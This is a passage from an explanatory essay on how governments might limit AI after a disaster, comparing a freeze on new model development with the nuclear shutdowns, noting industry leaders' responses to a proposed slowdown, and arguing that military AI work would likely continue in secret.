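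A complete ban on AI is unlikely because too many people and companies rely on it. But a government could stop the development of better models and let everyone keep the ones they have. This would be easier than restricting existing models, because most users would lose only improvements they had not yet seen. Japan's nuclear shutdown, by contrast, raised electricity bills almost at once.

The AI industry might also resist less than the nuclear industry did. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. Proposals for waiting periods, audits and limits on research compute already exist. On Birkland's view, this makes a disaster in 2027 more likely to lead to limits on research than the same disaster would have been in 2023.

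Armed forces would be the hardest users to restrict. The United States gave up rigid airships once its military had aeroplanes that could do the same work, but no other technology can replace advanced AI in finding software flaws or controlling large numbers of drones. The US Navy kept building nuclear submarines while American utilities were ordering no reactors. A government that stopped commercial AI training after a disaster might likewise let its military continue, and the most capable models would then be in secret military projects.
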